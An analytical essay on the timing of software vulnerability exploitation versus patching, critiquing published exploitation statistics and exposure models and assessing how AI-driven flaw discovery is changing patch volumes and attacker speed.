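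Prompt patching would also have protected owners before the first known attack in a fair number of cases. Attackers exploited 12 of the 41 n-days from 2023 within a week of the patch. An owner who installed every patch within a week would have been ahead of all known attackers on the other 29, or 21% of the 138 flaws. An owner who took a month would have been ahead on 18, or 13%. The benefit of patching is at least this large, since most owners are not the first victim.

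### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock, a website endorsed by prominent security experts, reports a much steeper decline. The table comes from its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* and groups flaws by the year in their CVE number. The mean excludes the highest and lowest 5% of values.

| Year | Mean days | Median days | Exploited on or before CVE publication | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
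| 2018 | 830 | 771 | 19% | 273 |
| 2019 | 613 | 485 | 22% | 295 |
| 2020 | 487 | 231 | 23% | 359 |
| 2021 | 304 | 68 | 31% | 486 |
| 2022 | 263 | 68 | 34% | 450 |
| 2023 | 127 | 5.3 | 42% | 505 |
| 2024 | 53 | 0.5 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 21 | 0.0 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 (part) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 68% | 44 |

For 2018, the Clock's mean is 13 times Mandiant's. The difference of more than 700 days probably comes from how each measure dates exploitation, because their starting events, patches and CVE records, are rarely that far apart. The Clock uses the date on which a catalogue recorded exploitation, while Mandiant's analysts estimate when attacks began. A flaw published in 2018 could not enter the KEV catalogue until at least 34 months later. For flaws published before 2022, the site fills gaps with dates from a database of exploit code. This lowers the median, but those dates show when exploit code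 first appeared rather than when the first attack occurred. Much of the Clock's fall from 771 days to 68 therefore reflects the arrival of catalogues that recorded attacks promptly.

The 2023 figure is 5 days in both series, but it is a median in the Clock and a mean in the other. The Clock's mean for that year is 127 days.

The Clock's zero-day counts are also much higher than those of other trackers. For 2024, jericho.blog found 320 on the Clock's site and 89 in VulnDB, while Google counted 78. The blog's author has a stake in VulnDB, but Google's similar figure supports the criticism. The Clock labels a flaw a zero-day if exploitation is recorded on or before the day its CVE is published, even if a patch was already available.

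Another of the Clock's rules removes any flaw with a recorded attack more than 180 days before publication, but keeps flaws attacked years after publication. The early ones are removed on the grounds that such dates usually come from CVE numbers assigned late. The rule would also discard many genuine cases, since the 18 zero-days in the 2012 study had been in use for 312 days on average before disclosure.

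jericho.blog doubts the site's forecast that the average will reach one minute in 2028, and with good reason. A curve can fit the yearly figures almost perfectly and still predict badly if part of the trend comes from better record-keeping. The site has since changed its presentation. By September 2026 Zero Day Clock was showing counts of listed flaws, with a note that the dates are those of the first listing, "not when exploitation began".

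### 242 days or 5 days

Figures that use only the KEV catalogue also conflict. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026), from the British consultancy Steelwise, gives a median of 242 days from CVE publication to KEV listing. *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), from Rapid7, which sells security monitoring, gives 5 days for 2025, down from 8.5 in 2024. Two other analyses, one by the cloud-security company Aviatrix and one by Barracuda's security chief (Kjoelen, 2026, *The KEV gap*), divide the catalogue in ways that explain most of the difference.

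| Source | KEV flaws counted | Median from publication to listing |
|---|---|---|
| Heaton | Whole catalogue (1,732) | 242 days |
| Aviatrix | Listed in 2022 (555) | 1,484 days |
| Aviatrix | Listed in 2023 to 2026 | 15 to 44 days |
| Kjoelen | Listed since 2023, published before 2022 (132) | about 5½ years |
| Kjoelen | Listed since 2023, published in 2022 or later (608) | 9 days |
| Rapid7 | Severe flaws newly disclosed in 2025 | 5 days |

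CISA spent 2022 listing flaws that attackers had used in previous years, some published as long ago as 2010. If all 555 flaws listed that year were more than a year old, then by a rough calculation, excluding them would lower Heaton's median from 242 days to about 50, and the share of flaws listed after more than a year from 45% to 19%. Some of the 555 were new, so the true effect is a little smaller. Heaton's advice not to neglect old flaws is sound, since attackers do return to them, but the figures do not show that the typical exploited flaw goes eight months without an attack.

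Rapid7's median of 5 days comes from the opposite kind of selection. It covers only severe, newly disclosed flaws that were already in the catalogue, which excludes almost all those that attackers began exploiting late. The mean for the same group was 28.5 days, so a minority took far longer than the median.

The unit of measurement can also change the result. Everywan (2026) reports a median delay of zero for the 201 flaws that CISA listed as exploited between January and 27 August 2026, but it subtracts calendar years, so a delay of zero means that the CVE number and the listing carry the same year. The mean delay is 1.76 years.

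Kjoelen's median for newer flaws rises slightly with each year of listing, from 6 days in 2023 to 9 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 14 in 2026. The grouping would produce some increase by itself, so the rise is weaker evidence against acceleration than it appears. Newer flaws are those published in 2022 or later, so they could be at most two years old when listed in 2023 but more than four years old when listed in 2026. Kjoelen also goes too far in inferring that a flaw listed within a week was almost certainly under attack before it became public, because an attack that begins on day 3 can lead to a listing by day 7.

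### Attacks that have not happened yet

Attackers seem to reach recent flaws quickly, partly because the slower attacks on them haven't happened yet. In Heaton's distribution, about 25% of flaws reached the catalogue within a week of publication, 32% within a month and 55% within a year. If every year's flaws followed this pattern, a researcher who waited long enough would find a median of 242 days from publication to listing. One who looked a year after publication would see only the flaws listed by then and find a median of about 15 days, and one who looked after 30 days would find a median of about 2 days. The 2022 backlog exaggerates these numbers, but the median will look shorter for newer flaws whenever some attacks come late.

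When the Zero Day Clock's figures were audited on 11 May 2026, flaws published in 2026 were at most 130 days old, while those from 2018 had been public for more than seven years. The figures in the last rows of its table will therefore rise as later attacks are recorded.

StackHawk (2026), a security company, accepts that this bias exists but argues that it can only pull an average towards zero, not below it. That is true only if no flaw is attacked before disclosure. For example, if attackers first use three flaws 10 days before disclosure, 5 days after it and 400 days after it, the mean is about 132 days after disclosure. Until the third attack happens, only the first two flaws can be counted, and their mean is −2.5 days.

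The same caution applies to the latest quarterly figures. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports Rapid7's findings for the third quarter of 2026. The company tracked 43 newly exploited severe flaws. Exploitation began within a week of disclosure in 71% of cases, and the average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days. With an average that short, either almost none of the flaws were attacked after several months, or the "average" is a median. Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without a password or any action by a user, which makes those flaws attractive for rapid attacks.

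The 71% covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it is not the chance that a new flaw will be attacked within a week. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited 0.8% of the severe flaws disclosed in 2025. If 71% of those attacks began in the first week, a newly disclosed severe flaw would have had about a 1 in 175 chance of being attacked in that week.

A fairer comparison uses flaws of the same age in each year. Garrity (2026) makes this comparison in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, using the catalogue of VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of exploitation from many more sources than CISA does. Roughly 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 entered the catalogue within 31 days of publication, close to the 196 and 194 that Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025. On this measure, early exploitation has not accelerated. Some of the newest flaws had been public for less than 31 days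 when Garrity counted, so the 2026 figure may still grow.

### What AI has changed so far

Makers and researchers have been disclosing far more flaws in 2026, with AI doing much of the searching. The effect on attacks is less clear. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives the report's main numbers. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by two thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

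Google attributes the increase to rapid attacks on selected high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days. Its analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and to study patches, announcements and proofs of concept, because this is easier than finding new flaws. The rise in exploited flaws has been observed, but AI's role in it is inferred from what the models can do and how some attackers have been seen using them.

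The main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which an AI research agent called Hacktron AI found without human direction. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of public disclosure, and five more within seven days. The case shows that several groups can soon exploit a flaw discovered by AI, but not that any of these six used AI to build their exploit.

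A shift towards n-days would also make the mean time to exploit misleading. Suppose the 127 flaws exploited in 2025 had a mean of −7 days, and attackers added 84 n-days the following year, each exploited four days after its patch. The mean would rise to about −3 days, which would look like a slowdown even though attackers were exploiting two thirds more flaws, all of the new ones within a week of the patch.

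VulnCheck's figures are less alarming than Google's. Of the flaws VulnCheck added to its catalogue in 2025, 28.93% showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. In the first half of 2026, the share was 23.43% of 495 flaws. (The Zero Day Clock's 54% for 2025 draws partly on the same catalogue, but it leaves out older flaws that attackers began exploiting that year.) Over the same period, the median time from CVE publication to listing in the catalogue fell from 120 days to 80.

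Garrity reads the shorter median as a sign of faster exploitation. It could also result from the growth in disclosures, which rose 45% compared with the previous six months. When more new flaws are available, attackers will use more of them, and the average age of exploited flaws will drop even if attackers take as long as before to exploit each one. The number of exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Attackers have also shown no preference for flaws found by AI. They had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, close to the rate for all flaws.

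VulnCheck and Google count different things. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added in early 2026 were in content management systems, the software that runs websites, and most of those were in add-ons for WordPress. Google's list is much shorter, so a jump in attacks on high-risk business software could stand out in its numbers but barely change VulnCheck's. Google's data also include July and August, the two months with the most disclosures. The figures are compatible with a recent increase confined to the more valuable targets, but eight months of data are not enough to establish one.

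Sceptics can point out that the steep fall came before capable AI agents existed. Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that fall had happened by 2023. The fall also has other possible explanations. Charrier and colleagues describe commercial surveillance companies selling zero-day access to more customers, and Chinese espionage groups apparently sharing exploits more quickly among themselves. Kutscher does not think breaches in 2025 were the direct result of AI. As late as October 2026, Pogorelec quoted Christiaan Beek, Rapid7's head of threat intelligence, as saying that AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI as an operational part of an attack.

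The objection is a convincing reason not to attribute the fall from 63 days to 5 to AI, but it is weaker for 2026. Investigators see what an exploit does on a victim's machine but can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote it, so 8% is probably an underestimate of how often attackers used AI.

Google replies that AI widens the group of people who can attack early, and expects it to bring exploit development within reach of attackers at every skill level. By November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said attackers' use of AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". If this is right, the time to exploit is a poor measure of the change. An expert group may already attack on day 2 without AI. If AI lets fifty less skilled groups attack on day 4, instead of waiting weeks for someone to publish a working exploit, many more machines will come under attack before their owners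 patch them, but the time to exploit will still be 2 days.

A better test is to count how many separate groups attack a flaw within a week of its disclosure and track that number over several years. Six groups attacked BeyondTrust's software, which is suggestive, but five groups used the SharePoint flaw in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues saw Chinese groups attacking closer to disclosure before the recent jump in AI capability. VulnCheck's steady count of early exploitation is also inconclusive, because it counts each flaw once, however many groups use it.

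## How the two delays combine into exposure

An unpatched machine is in danger only while somebody has a working exploit for it. Exposure is therefore the time a machine stays unpatched while a working exploit exists, averaged over all affected machines. If the owners of three machines install a patch on days 2, 10 and 60, and an exploit appears on day 5, the machines are exposed for 0, 5 and 55 days, an average of 20. An exploit on day 0 would raise the average to 24.

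Calculating exposure requires the date when a working exploit first exists. The time-to-exploit figures that security companies publish measure the time to the first known attack, which may come later, so using them tends to underestimate how long exposure lasts.

### Lohn and Jackson's model

In their 2022 model, Lohn and Jackson estimate what share of machines attackers could exploit on each day after a flaw becomes public. The model covers flaws that have no patch at disclosure, and it has three parts:

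- Share of flaws with a patch by day t: 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)
- Share of machines that have installed a patch t days after its release: 1 − e^(−t/144)
- Share of flaws with an exploit by day t: 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

The first two are the curves for patch release and installation described earlier, with a half-life of about 100 days for installation. The third comes from a study of ExploitDB, a public archive of exploit code. Its power term rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so half of all flaws have an exploit by about day 50. The last factor keeps the share below 100%, because some flaws never get an exploit. The formula peaks at 80% on day 442 and then declines, which is wrong because existing exploits don't disappear, but this does not affect results for the first year.

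A machine's total wait is the time until the patch comes out plus the time until its owner installs it. To find the share of machines patched by day t, the model multiplies the chance of a release on each possible day by the chance of installation within the days that remain, then adds up the results. This operation is called a convolution. The exploitable share is the share of machines still unpatched multiplied by the share of flaws with an exploit.

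| Days since disclosure | Machines unpatched | Flaws with an exploit | Exploitable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 30% | 29% |
| 55 | 78% | 52% | 41% |
| 100 | 60% | 62% | 37% |
| 365 | 11% | 79% | 8.5% |

The share of machines that are exploitable rises while attackers are still writing exploits, peaks at 41% on day 55, and falls as patches spread. Exposure is the area under this curve, roughly 90 days per machine over the first year.

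The convolution printed in the paper is wrong. It multiplies two cumulative functions, each giving the chance that something has happened by a certain day. One of them should be a density, which gives the chance that it happens on that day. As printed, the result would grow past 100%. The corrected equation reproduces the 41% and the 8.5%, so the error seems to be in the printed formula and not in the calculations.

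Lohn and Jackson then change one part at a time to see which technologies would matter most. The table gives the exploitable share on day 100, recalculated from their equations.

| Change to the model | Exploitable share on day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Patches written instantly | 31% |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% |
| Patches and exploits both written instantly | 50% |
| Patches installed five times faster | 10% |
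| Exploits written instantly, patches installed five times faster | 15% |

Writing patches faster barely helps, because most of the wait comes after release. Installing them five times faster cuts the share of machines exploitable on day 100 to about a quarter of its original value. In their policy brief, Lohn and Jackson call this a 400% decrease, which can only mean that the original share is four times as large. They also report that faster installation lowers the peak by about 25%, although solving the published equations again gives a reduction nearer 30%. Even if attackers had exploits on the first day, fivefold faster installation would leave fewer machines exploitable on day 100 than in the original model.

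The scenario with instant exploits gives attackers an exploit for every flaw and also gives it to them immediately. If AI made exploit writing instant but still produced exploits for only 80% of flaws, the day-100 share would be 48%. About half of the rise from 37% to 60% therefore comes from exploiting more flaws, and the rest from speed. These are different capabilities for forecasts, because a model might exploit the easy flaws quickly and still fail on the hard ones.

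Most flaws already have a patch at disclosure, so the rows with instant patches describe them better. In those rows, the exploitable share on day 100 is 31%, or 50% if exploits are also instant.

The model also assumes that the three delays are independent. Suppose half of all flaws have an exploit and 60% of machines are unpatched on average. Multiplying the two gives an exploitable share of 30%. But if owners hurry to fix the flaws that have exploits, so that only 40% of machines are unpatched for those and 80% for the others, the true share is 20%. If attackers instead concentrate on products that are hard to patch, and the two percentages are reversed, the true share is 40%. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that flaws that are quick to exploit may also be quick to patch. The Moody's half-lives of 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 days for others are consistent with this, though the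 difference is modest.

The age of the inputs is a bigger problem for anyone using the numbers today. The installation rate comes from the desktop study by Nappa and colleagues, whose data end around 2012. For nine of the ten programs, the typical half-life ranged from 15 days for Chrome to 268 days for the QuickTime media player. For the tenth, no patch had reached half of the vulnerable computers by the end of the study. The exploit curve reflects the work of human developers before 2019. The model's ranking of technologies is more reliable than its percentages, because the ranking depends mainly on installation being slower than patch writing, which is still true.

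### When the exploit comes after the patch

In a simpler case, a flaw's patch is available on day 0 and its exploit appears on day T. A machine patched on day X is exposed for X − T days, or not at all if its owner patched it before the exploit appeared. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses the same rule for individual flaws in a model where repair work forms a queue.

Averaged over all machines, exposure is the area under the survival curve S(t), the share still unpatched, from day T onwards. If patching is exponential with a mean delay of M days, then S(t) = e^(−t/M), and

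average exposure = M × e^(−T/M).

The factor e^(−T/M) is the share of machines still unpatched when the exploit appears. The factor M is the average number of days those machines then stay exposed, because under an exponential curve a machine that has already waited 30 days has the same expected wait ahead of it as a new one.

Subtracting the average exploit delay from the average patch delay does not give the average exposure. If patching takes 30 days on average and the exploit appears on day 30, the difference is zero, but 37% of machines are still unpatched on that day and average exposure is 11 days.

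| Mean patching delay | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 5 | Exploit on day 1 | Exploit on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 days | 117 | 139 | 143 | 144 |
| 30 days | 11 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| 5 days | 0.012 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5 |

The slow patcher in the top row was badly exposed even when exploits took a month to appear. Moving the exploit from day 30 to day 0 raises its exposure by 23%, and most of that increase comes from the move to day 5. The fast patcher in the bottom row was almost fully protected when exploits took a month, because only one machine in 400 was still unpatched by then. Its average exposure was 18 minutes. With an exploit on day 0, the average is five days, about 400 times as long.

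Once exploits appear much sooner than owners install patches, speeding them up further adds little exposure. This has long been true for organisations that take months to patch, but for those that patch within a week it becomes true only when exploits take a day or two. AI that shortens exploit writing from a month to a day therefore removes most of the advantage of patching quickly, and increases the exposure of slow patchers by a smaller proportion.

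The fast patcher's 400-fold increase amounts to only 5 more days of exposure, while the slow patcher gains 27. If harm grew in proportion to exposed days, most of the additional harm would still fall on slow patchers. But an attack may sweep the internet once, soon after an exploit appears, as a worm does. The harm then depends on the share of machines still unpatched at that moment. As the exploit moves from day 30 to day 0, this share rises from 81% to 100% for the slow patcher and from 0.25% to 100% for the fast one.

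Some exposed days may also be more dangerous than others. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fits a curve in which the risk that attackers exploit a flaw falls as the flaw ages. The fitted shape parameter is 0.605, where 1 would mean equal danger every day. At 0.5, near the lower end of the paper's recommended range, the risk on day 90 is about a tenth of the risk on day 1. With each day weighted by the fitted curve, moving the exploit from day 30 to day 0 raises the slow patcher's exposure by 67% instead of 23%, because the added days are the ones that count most. The 67% figure assumes that attackers lose interest as the flaw ages. If they lose interest as the exploit ages instead, the increase is 23% again.

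Murphy and Stone argue that slow organisations can no longer settle for catching up with today's leading defenders, because exploits will arrive earlier. The formula shows how much faster they would need to patch. Against exploits that appeared on day 30, a mean delay of 5 days gave an exposure of 18 minutes. To be equally safe when exploits appear on day 5, an organisation needs a mean delay of 1.1 days. When they appear on day 0, it needs a mean delay of 18 minutes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that users may tolerate only one restart a day. If a patch can come out at any hour and machines restart once a day, the average wait is 12 hours, 40 times the 18-minute target. Murphy and Stone are right that organisations will need to patch faster, but patching alone cannot meet the target for the fastest exploits.

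In an older study, Nappa and colleagues found that exploits appeared a median of 19 days after disclosure. With a mean delay of 144 days, the formula predicts that 12% of machines would be patched by then, which fits the study's median of at most 14%. This is a weak test because the 144 days come from the same study, but it suggests that the exponential curve is adequate for the first few weeks.

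### What a long tail changes

The exponential curve fits poorly later on, when the remaining machines are those that owners patch very slowly. In data from Nappa and colleagues, Chrome patches reached half of vulnerable users in 15 days. On an exponential curve, they would have reached 90% by day 50, but they took 246 days, partly because the study counted copies of the browser that people had installed but rarely opened.

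The earlier example of 1,000 machines shows how such a tail affects exposure. Of these machines, 900 have a patching half-life of 10 days and 100 have one of 300 days. The formula applies to each group separately.

| Machines | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 0 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 fast | 1.8 days | 14 days | eightfold |
| 100 slow | 404 days | 433 days | 7% |
| All 1,000 | 42 days | 56 days | 34% |

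Nine machines in ten are patched quickly, but the average exposure across all machines behaves like the slow group's. When the exploit appears on day 30, the slow tenth accounts for 96% of all exposure. The average therefore rises only moderately when exploits appear sooner, even though exposure increases eightfold for most machines.

Relying on the half-life alone leads to the opposite mistake. Half of the 1,000 machines have the patch after 11.6 days. A single exponential curve with that half-life gives an exposure of 2.8 days for an exploit on day 30 and 17 days for one on day 0. The curve understates exposure in both cases, especially for the day-30 exploit, and exaggerates the proportional increase in exposure when the exploit comes earlier.

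Real patching data show the same pattern. Qualys calls the area under the survival curve "Risk Mass". Joining the points in its 2024–25 table gives an estimate of about 67 exposed days per instance in the first year after a flaw enters the KEV catalogue. Half of those days come after day 91, by which time only about a fifth of instances remain open. If attackers had no exploit until day 28, the total would be 51 days, so moving the exploit from day 28 to day 0 raises exposure by about 30%. On an exponential curve with the same 17-day half-life, that change would triple exposure.

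These totals start at the KEV listing, not patch release, and stop after a year, when 9% of instances are still open. A longer observation period would make the tail's share even larger. Faster exploits therefore probably increase total exposure across a whole population of machines by tens of percent, while the increase for promptly patched machines is many times greater.

### When the exploit comes before the patch

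A firm that patches quickly can still be exposed if attackers have the exploit first. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, used the history of 350 campaigns by 86 specialised hacking groups between 2008 and 2020 to estimate how firms with different update policies would have fared. They looked at five common Windows programs, including Office and Flash Player. Compared with a firm that updated immediately, a firm that waited one month before installing each update would have had 4.9 times the odds of compromise, and one that waited three months would have had 9.1 times the odds.

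The first month of delay thus raised the odds of compromise almost fivefold, and the next two months nearly doubled them again. This flattening is consistent with many exploits appearing within weeks of the update. But even if a firm had updated immediately, 14–33% of the attacks aimed at it would have succeeded. For a firm starting at 14%, waiting one month would raise that share to about 44%, and waiting three months would raise it to about 60%.

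If the exploit appears L days before the patch, every machine is exposed for those L days, and then for as long as its owner takes to install the patch:

average exposure = L + M.

Installing patches faster reduces only M. Users took an average of 137 days to fix the WinRAR flaw, and Qualys reports that exploits were already circulating 110 days before disclosure, for a total exposure of 247 days. If users had installed the fix twice as fast, exposure would have fallen by only 28%.

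The gap is usually shorter than that. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, the 59 flaws with a patch dated after the first evidence of exploitation had a median gap of 7.6 days. Half of the gaps were between 3.8 and 22.4 days, and the longest was 489 days. The true gaps are probably longer, since catalogues often list flaws late. Mosk (2026) cites similar figures in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, with patches arriving a median of 9 days and an average of 34 days after someone detects an attack on a zero-day.

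Average exposure depends on mean delays, which a few very long ones pull upwards. With L at 34 days, a patcher with a mean delay of 5 days is exposed to each zero-day for 39 days on average, and one with a mean delay of 144 days is exposed for 178. For the fast patcher, 87% of this exposure comes before a fix exists, when it can only switch systems off, shield them in some other way or press the maker for a fix.

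The 400-fold increase applies only to flaws that have a patch before they have an exploit, so the increase across all flaws, including zero-days, is much smaller. If one flaw in ten is a zero-day with a 34-day gap between exploit and patch, the fast patcher's average exposure roughly doubles, from 3.9 days to 8.4, when the other exploits appear on day 0 instead of day 30. If seven flaws in ten are zero-days, as in Mandiant's set of exploited flaws from 2023, it rises only from 27 days to 29.

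The second calculation probably understates the change because it treats a day before the patch as equal to a day after it. Often only one group has a zero-day exploit and uses it sparingly, while attackers of every kind can study a published patch. When exploits appear sooner, the fast patcher mainly loses its protection against this wider set of attackers.

An exploit can also arrive before the user's patch when a fix is already public, because code often passes through several organisations before it reaches the user. Android phones run a version of the open-source Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux developers publish a fix, and Google then has to add it to Android and deliver it to each phone. *Aftershock* (2026) measured this delay for Google's Pixel phones. Among fixes that reached the phones, the median delay was 181 days from the public Linux fix and 149.5 days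 from the public CVE record. Most of the delay came in the last step, between Android's shared version of the kernel and the Pixel phones.

An attacker who studied the Linux fix and had an exploit after 30 days would therefore have 151 days before the phone's owner had an update to install. If phones then took 5 days on average to install it, exposure would be 156 days. An exploit on the day of the Linux fix would raise exposure to 186 days, an increase of only 19%. By this measure the phone is patched slowly, even though its owner installs every update within a week.

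## What makes patching slower or faster

The exposure calculations above use a patch adoption curve from past data and change only the date of the exploit. But AI also increases the number of flaws that owners have to patch, which could slow patching, and it can help people write, test and deliver fixes, which could speed it up. Forecasting with an old curve means assuming that these effects cancel out.

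### Record numbers of fixes

Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month. A year ago it averaged around 100 fixes a month, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). The table shows how much the releases have grown since the summer of 2026. The July count comes from *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026), the August count from *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026), the September count from *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (Kapko, 2026), and the last two from *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026). Other outlets' counts differ slightly.

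| Release in 2026 | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| July | 570 |
| August | about 620 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,094 |

Microsoft attributes the growth to AI-aided discovery. *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count from Microsoft's data by KBY Technologies, a small IT firm, puts the total at 5,552 flaws by 30 November, 4.7 times the 2025 figure. That implies a 2025 total of about 1,180, fewer than Microsoft fixed in October 2026 alone.

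The number of Microsoft flaws marked as exploited did not grow with the total. KBY Technologies counted 23 in 2025 and 21 in 2026. Schneier, a security expert, had already called the September record a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws, is more cautious. Otto quotes him as saying that attackers are using fewer zero-days because AI is better at studying patches than at finding flaws in closed-source software. If Childs is right, attacks have moved to the weeks after release, and a count made on release day does not include them.

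The number of flaws is also a poor measure of the work needed to patch them. Windows had 726 of November's flaws and Office had 174. A Windows computer receives the month's Windows fixes as one cumulative update, so its owner can fix hundreds of flaws with one restart. Fixes for the 271 bugs that Mythos found in Firefox 150 likewise reached users in one new version of the browser. The work grows mainly when fixes arrive in separate releases for separate products, or when administrators have to test how each change affects their own systems.

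Many of the new flaws may not need urgent attention. In *Security Stagflation*, Atkinson reports an analysis by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, which found that only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were either in the KEV catalogue or had more than a 10% chance of exploitation according to a public scoring model. The number of such flaws had stayed nearly flat, so FIRST concluded that teams that use these criteria to choose what to patch should not need to grow in proportion to the total number of disclosed flaws.

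FIRST published its analysis in June, before the largest releases. Its argument also depends on the scoring model continuing to identify the right 7%. Such models learn from past attacks. If AI makes it easy to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore, some of the other 93% will become urgent. Atkinson, security chief at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, accepts most of FIRST's objection and concludes that the scarce resource is the ability to tell which flaws matter.

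### A "speed of light" for remediation

The Qualys records behind Verizon's 2026 report cover an earlier rise in volume. Over four years, instances linked to the KEV catalogue grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, while the median time from detection to closure held at 9 days (Abbasi, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Qualys). The numbers below are those totals multiplied by the shares still open on day 28.

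| Millions of instances | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 68.7 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Closed by day 28 after KEV listing | 38 | 216 | 343 |
| Still open on day 28 | 31 | 80 | 184 |

Abbasi concludes that volume has outgrown the capacity organisations built up over years. The table supports this only for the latest year, when the total rose by 78% and closures by 59%. Over the whole period, closures by day 28 grew ninefold, slightly more than the total. Teams with a fixed capacity could not have increased closures that much. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, whose owners have their own staff, and some from updates that each close many instances at once. In either case, the number of instances can rise substantially without slowing the typical repair.

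Abbasi interprets the "speed of light" that Verizon saw in the steady first-week results as a limit on processes that depend on "human triage, change-windows, and approval gates". On that reading, the limit comes from how organisations choose to work, and a browser that updates itself can already patch faster than it allows. This suits Qualys' business, but it fits the data better than a physical limit does, because a delay spent mostly waiting for a meeting or a maintenance window should stay about the same whether ten patches are waiting or fifty.

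Abbasi reports that in 2024–25 organisations patched 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than a year earlier, but the share patched this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi blames the volume. The share would also fall if CISA listed flaws sooner after disclosure, because owners would then have less time to patch before the listing.

All of these figures predate the releases of more than 1,000 fixes.

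### When fixes arrive faster than teams can install them

If a team can handle 100 patches a week and 120 arrive, its backlog grows by 20 a week for as long as the imbalance lasts. After a year the backlog is 1,040 patches, and a patch that joins the end of the line waits more than ten weeks, even though the team works as fast as it did at the start.

Waits lengthen well before arrivals reach capacity. In the simplest standard queueing model, with random arrivals and random repair times, the average time from arrival to completion is

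1 / (capacity − arrivals).

| Patches arriving per week (capacity 100) | Average time to completion |
|---|---|
| 80 | 8 hours |
| 95 | 1.4 days |
| 99 | 7 days |
| 100 or more | grows without limit |

Going from 80 patches a week to 99 increases the workload by only 24% but makes the average patch take 20 times as long. A team can therefore keep up for years and then suddenly fall behind. The steady nine-day median suggests that most organisations in the Qualys data were not close to this point, or added capacity as they approached it.

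In Faghani's model, discovery drains a pool of hidden flaws and new code refills it, so the surge in discoveries lasts only while there is a backlog of old flaws to find. For example, a program might have 1,000 hidden flaws and gain 10 new ones a month, while researchers find 1% of the pool each month, which is also 10. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, researchers at first find about 100 a month. As the pool shrinks, the rate falls to 37 a month after a year and 18 after two years. It eventually returns to 10, because in the long run researchers can't find flaws faster than programmers create them.

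Even a temporary surge can leave a backlog that lasts for years. If the team in this example can fix 20 flaws a month, twice as many as it used to need to fix, its backlog peaks at about 580 flaws after 22 months. The team doesn't clear it until seven and a half years after the surge began.

Microsoft's fixes fell from 1,413 in October to 1,094 in November. This may mean that fewer flaws remain that models can find, but one month proves little. Schneier predicted in September that the numbers would continue to rise as the models improved. A better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the number of findable flaws can rise again.

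### If AI speeds up both sides equally

Queueing models can also test the common hope that defenders will be no worse off if AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor. Two 2026 papers with some authors in common reach different answers.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats each flaw as a job that leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it, whichever happens first. In the paper's example, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them, or 41%. When AI makes arrivals, patching and attacks all four times as fast, the typical backlog and the share exploited stay the same, but successful attacks rise to 8.24 per unit of time because four times as many flaws arrive. If arrivals and attacks speed up but patching does not, attackers exploit 66% of flaws.

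In the example, attacks grow exactly fourfold when both sides accelerate equally, and they grow faster than that (6.4 times) only when defenders accelerate less than attackers. The example therefore does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that attacks can grow faster than the speed-up factor even under equal acceleration.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that attract more attackers the longer they stay open, with each attacker drawing in others. In its model, before any speed-up from AI, a flaw suffers 34 attacks on average before defenders patch it. When AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, that average becomes infinite, because the few flaws that defenders overlook for a long time attract so many attacks. Most flaws would still suffer a limited number.

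The result depends on which rates are doubled, and the paper's formula gives very different results for other choices. The paper doubles the rate at which a flaw attracts attackers and the rates at which defenders find and patch flaws, but not the rate at which new flaws arrive or the rate at which attackers finish and move on. The attacker population grows at the difference between attraction and departure, so doubling attraction but not departure nearly quadruples its growth rate, from 0.15 to 0.55. The defenders' discovery rate only doubles, from 0.25 to 0.50, so the attackers' growth rate overtakes it.

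| Rates that double | Expected attacks per flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Attraction, discovery and patching (the paper's example) | unlimited |
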